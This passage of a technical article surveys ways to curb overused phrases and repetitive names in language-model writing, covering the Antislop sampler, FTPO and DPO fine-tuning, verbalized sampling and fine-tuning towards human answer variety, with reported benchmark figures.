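
Paech and colleagues built their list of Gemma's overused phrases with Antislop, a system that can also block such phrases as a model writes. It compares how often each word and each two- or three-word phrase appears in the model's stories and in human text. It drops common function words before counting phrases, so it finds "heart hammered ribs" but can't find "not X but Y", whose fixed words are all function words. Users have to supply such patterns themselves.

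The Antislop sampler then watches the text as the model generates it. Suppose "voice barely above a whisper" is on the list. When the whole phrase appears, the sampler returns to the position of its first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete ban). The sampler chooses only among tokens that are still reasonably likely compared with the top candidate. If it picks the same token again, the phrase stays in the text.

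A partial ban on a phrase allows some exceptions. In one of Paech and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. A ban of strength 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which makes "Mural" about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry". The example excludes any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word, so the model still chooses "Tapestry". In stories, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of listed phrases but still let the model use one when the prompt demanded it three times.

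This safeguard may protect the wrong uses of a rhetorical habit. It allows a phrase when the model assigns it a high probability, and a model with a strong habit may give "isn't" a high probability after "A diary" whether or not anyone needs a correction. It is also much easier for a model to follow an explicit request to use a phrase than to recognise that a user has misunderstood something.

To suppress corrective negation, Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns for several of its forms, such as "It isn't X. It's Y", and had the sampler go back to the start of each match and sample again. The rate in a small Qwen3 model fell to zero, but no pattern covers "rather than", and the test didn't count phrasings that may have replaced the suppressed ones. The patterns match useful corrections as well as pointless ones.

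Simple token banning is an even cruder method that forbids the first token of an unwanted phrase everywhere, so a ban on "catatonic" can also block every other word whose first token is "cat". With 8,000 listed phrases, it reduced Gemma 3 12B's writing score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. The sampler removed all the listed phrases, and its writing score was slightly above the original model's. But going back and choosing again reduced the rate of text generation by 69% with 1,000 phrases and 96% with 8,000.

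### Training the ban into the model

FTPO, the training method that outperformed DPO on overused phrases, avoids that delay. The sampler supplies its training pairs, and this loss raises the alternatives in each pair above the rejected token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

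$\Delta_c$ is the model's raw score for alternative $c$ minus its raw score for the rejected token, and $m$ is the lead at which training should stop. With $m$ set to 2, an alternative with the same score as the rejected token has a weight of 1, and one that leads by 1 has a weight of 0.5. An alternative that leads by 2 is about seven times as likely as the rejected token and no longer contributes.

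FTPO also penalises large changes to the scores of the alternatives and the rejected token. A stronger penalty gives a higher writing score but removes fewer of the listed phrases. At the default setting, FTPO removed 84.5% of the phrases and the writing score stayed at 67.9. Without the penalty, it removed 94.5% but the writing score fell to 39.7. With a penalty eight times the default, it removed only 55.9% and the writing score was 69.7.

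DPO on the same kind of pairs did more damage than FTPO, especially to stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition builds up. On these stories, the original Gemma model scored 51.3, the FTPO models 47.5 to 52.3, and the DPO models 26.9 to 36.6. DPO lost less quality at a higher β. At a β of 1, it lost less than 1% but removed 74.7% of a 1,000-phrase list, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. On a school mathematics test, the FTPO models stayed within about one percentage point of the original, while the DPO models lost two to four points.

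These tests show that FTPO largely preserved the model's general abilities. They don't show whether a sentence kept its meaning when a different word replaced the listed one, and language models gave all the writing scores. FTPO also worked less well on some models, removing 89% of the listed phrases from a Mistral model but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model was so prone to repetition that Paech and colleagues had to restrict its training.

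### Whether other habits take over

A score based on a fixed list can't show whether the model has started to overuse other phrases. Antislop can run again after the first ban, find these phrases and add them to the list. However, the published settings for the 2,000-phrase list add none automatically in later rounds.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured repetition without a list of names, by calculating the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six names are all different, the chance is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 13%. Across 19 models it averaged 7.3%. When the prompt banned each model's 20 most common names, the average fell to about 1.6%, but repetition of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, called 44 characters Hemlock. They call this a balloon effect, because suppressing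 one name makes others more common. They also saw it in Gemma after FTPO training suppressed the listed names.

Total repetition still fell by more than three quarters, so the replacement was only partial. But the new names were often odd. The share of English names that appear in a US register of real names fell from 52% to 20%. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, had rarely named its characters before it was given the list. It then began naming them and used "Zorvath" 78 times, so its repetition increased.

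A ban on "not X but Y" could have similar effects, but the effects of banning a name are a poor guide to their size. A writer can replace Elara with almost any name but has only a few common ways to phrase a contrast. To detect a switch from one form to another, researchers would need to count all the common forms, including "rather than" and "X, not Y".

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

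Verbalized sampling addresses a different problem, a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method as a remedy for typicality bias, argue that the most typical response depends on the kind of request. When the user asks for one joke, it is the most stereotypical joke, but when the user asks for several with probabilities, it is a varied set that more closely resembles what the model saw in pre-training.

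Independent evidence suggests that models can describe variety better than they can produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models gave the same option in more than 94% of separate calls when every option should have been equally likely.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times over a direct request. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes together, which scored 2.93 even without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one prompt. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers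 with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plainer request.

Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the variety lost in preference tuning. With direct requests for poems, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30%, compared with 45.4% for the base model.

But these scores measure differences in meaning and shared wording, and Zhang and colleagues didn't count rhetorical devices. In their own examples, direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three stories about a vanished woman called Elara, while verbalized sampling produced stories about an email, the last star and a DJ who collapses. Two of these last three still use the familiar "not X but Y" pattern. The star's end "wasn't a violent explosion, no supernova spectacle, just a gentle fade", and the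 DJ's music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". Three stories are too few to establish a rate, but they show that new plots can come with the same sentence pattern.

The method can reduce a specific habit if the request targets it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.8%. But one model's favourite, Elara, stayed in first place throughout a run of 209 stories, because each request started afresh. They therefore added a running count of names and chose among the sets with the formula

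$$P(i) \propto \hat{p}_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's stated probability for set $i$, $s_i$ measures how overused its names are, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If two sets have stated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and overuse scores of 0.10 and 0.01, a $\lambda$ of 10 gives the second set a 62% chance of selection. A stricter version, which rejects any set containing an overused name, brought the chance of a shared name down to 0.4%. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

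The strict version kept more realistic names than the ban did, and 44% of its English names were in the register. In a small blind comparison, readers thought the strict version's names were more natural than the original model's in six of the eight cases where they had a preference, but that could be chance.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for other kinds of repetition, but they have not tested it on rhetorical devices. Unlike replacing a name, removing a corrective negation requires rewriting the rest of the sentence. A running count would detect a habit that isn't visible in any single answer, but it would also penalise useful corrections unless something else checked the context.

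### Fine-tuning towards human variety

Fine-tuning on human answers could in principle teach a model both how often people use a device and when. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this idea for the variety of a model's answers. It divides the chance that two of the model's answers to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers were as varied as people's. If people's answers split 50%, 30% and 20% among three options, two of them match 38% of the time. If the model's answers split 80%, 15% and 5%, two of them match 66.5% of the time, so the ratio is 1.75.

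On three large social surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough SFT on real respondents' answers, all four had ratios close to 1. In a second experiment with human solutions to programming problems, some models started above 1 and others below, and SFT moved them towards 1. SFT therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's output if the examples are varied and numerous enough.

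*PRISM* (2026) instead trains a model so that users can steer it towards different kinds of correct answer. In mathematics and programming, this kept answers varied during later reinforcement learning. Neither study counted stylistic devices, and a model could match human variety while still ending too many answers with a corrective negation.

The examples would matter as much as the method. Boggia's SFT data contained only plain text, so the model learned to drop the device almost entirely. Answers from people would include corrections where the writers thought them necessary. They would also include some unneeded ones, since a third of the human uses in Peng and colleagues' sample were optional. Such answers may be hard to collect now, since Schaeffer and colleagues suspected language models of writing most of the "human" answers they gathered.
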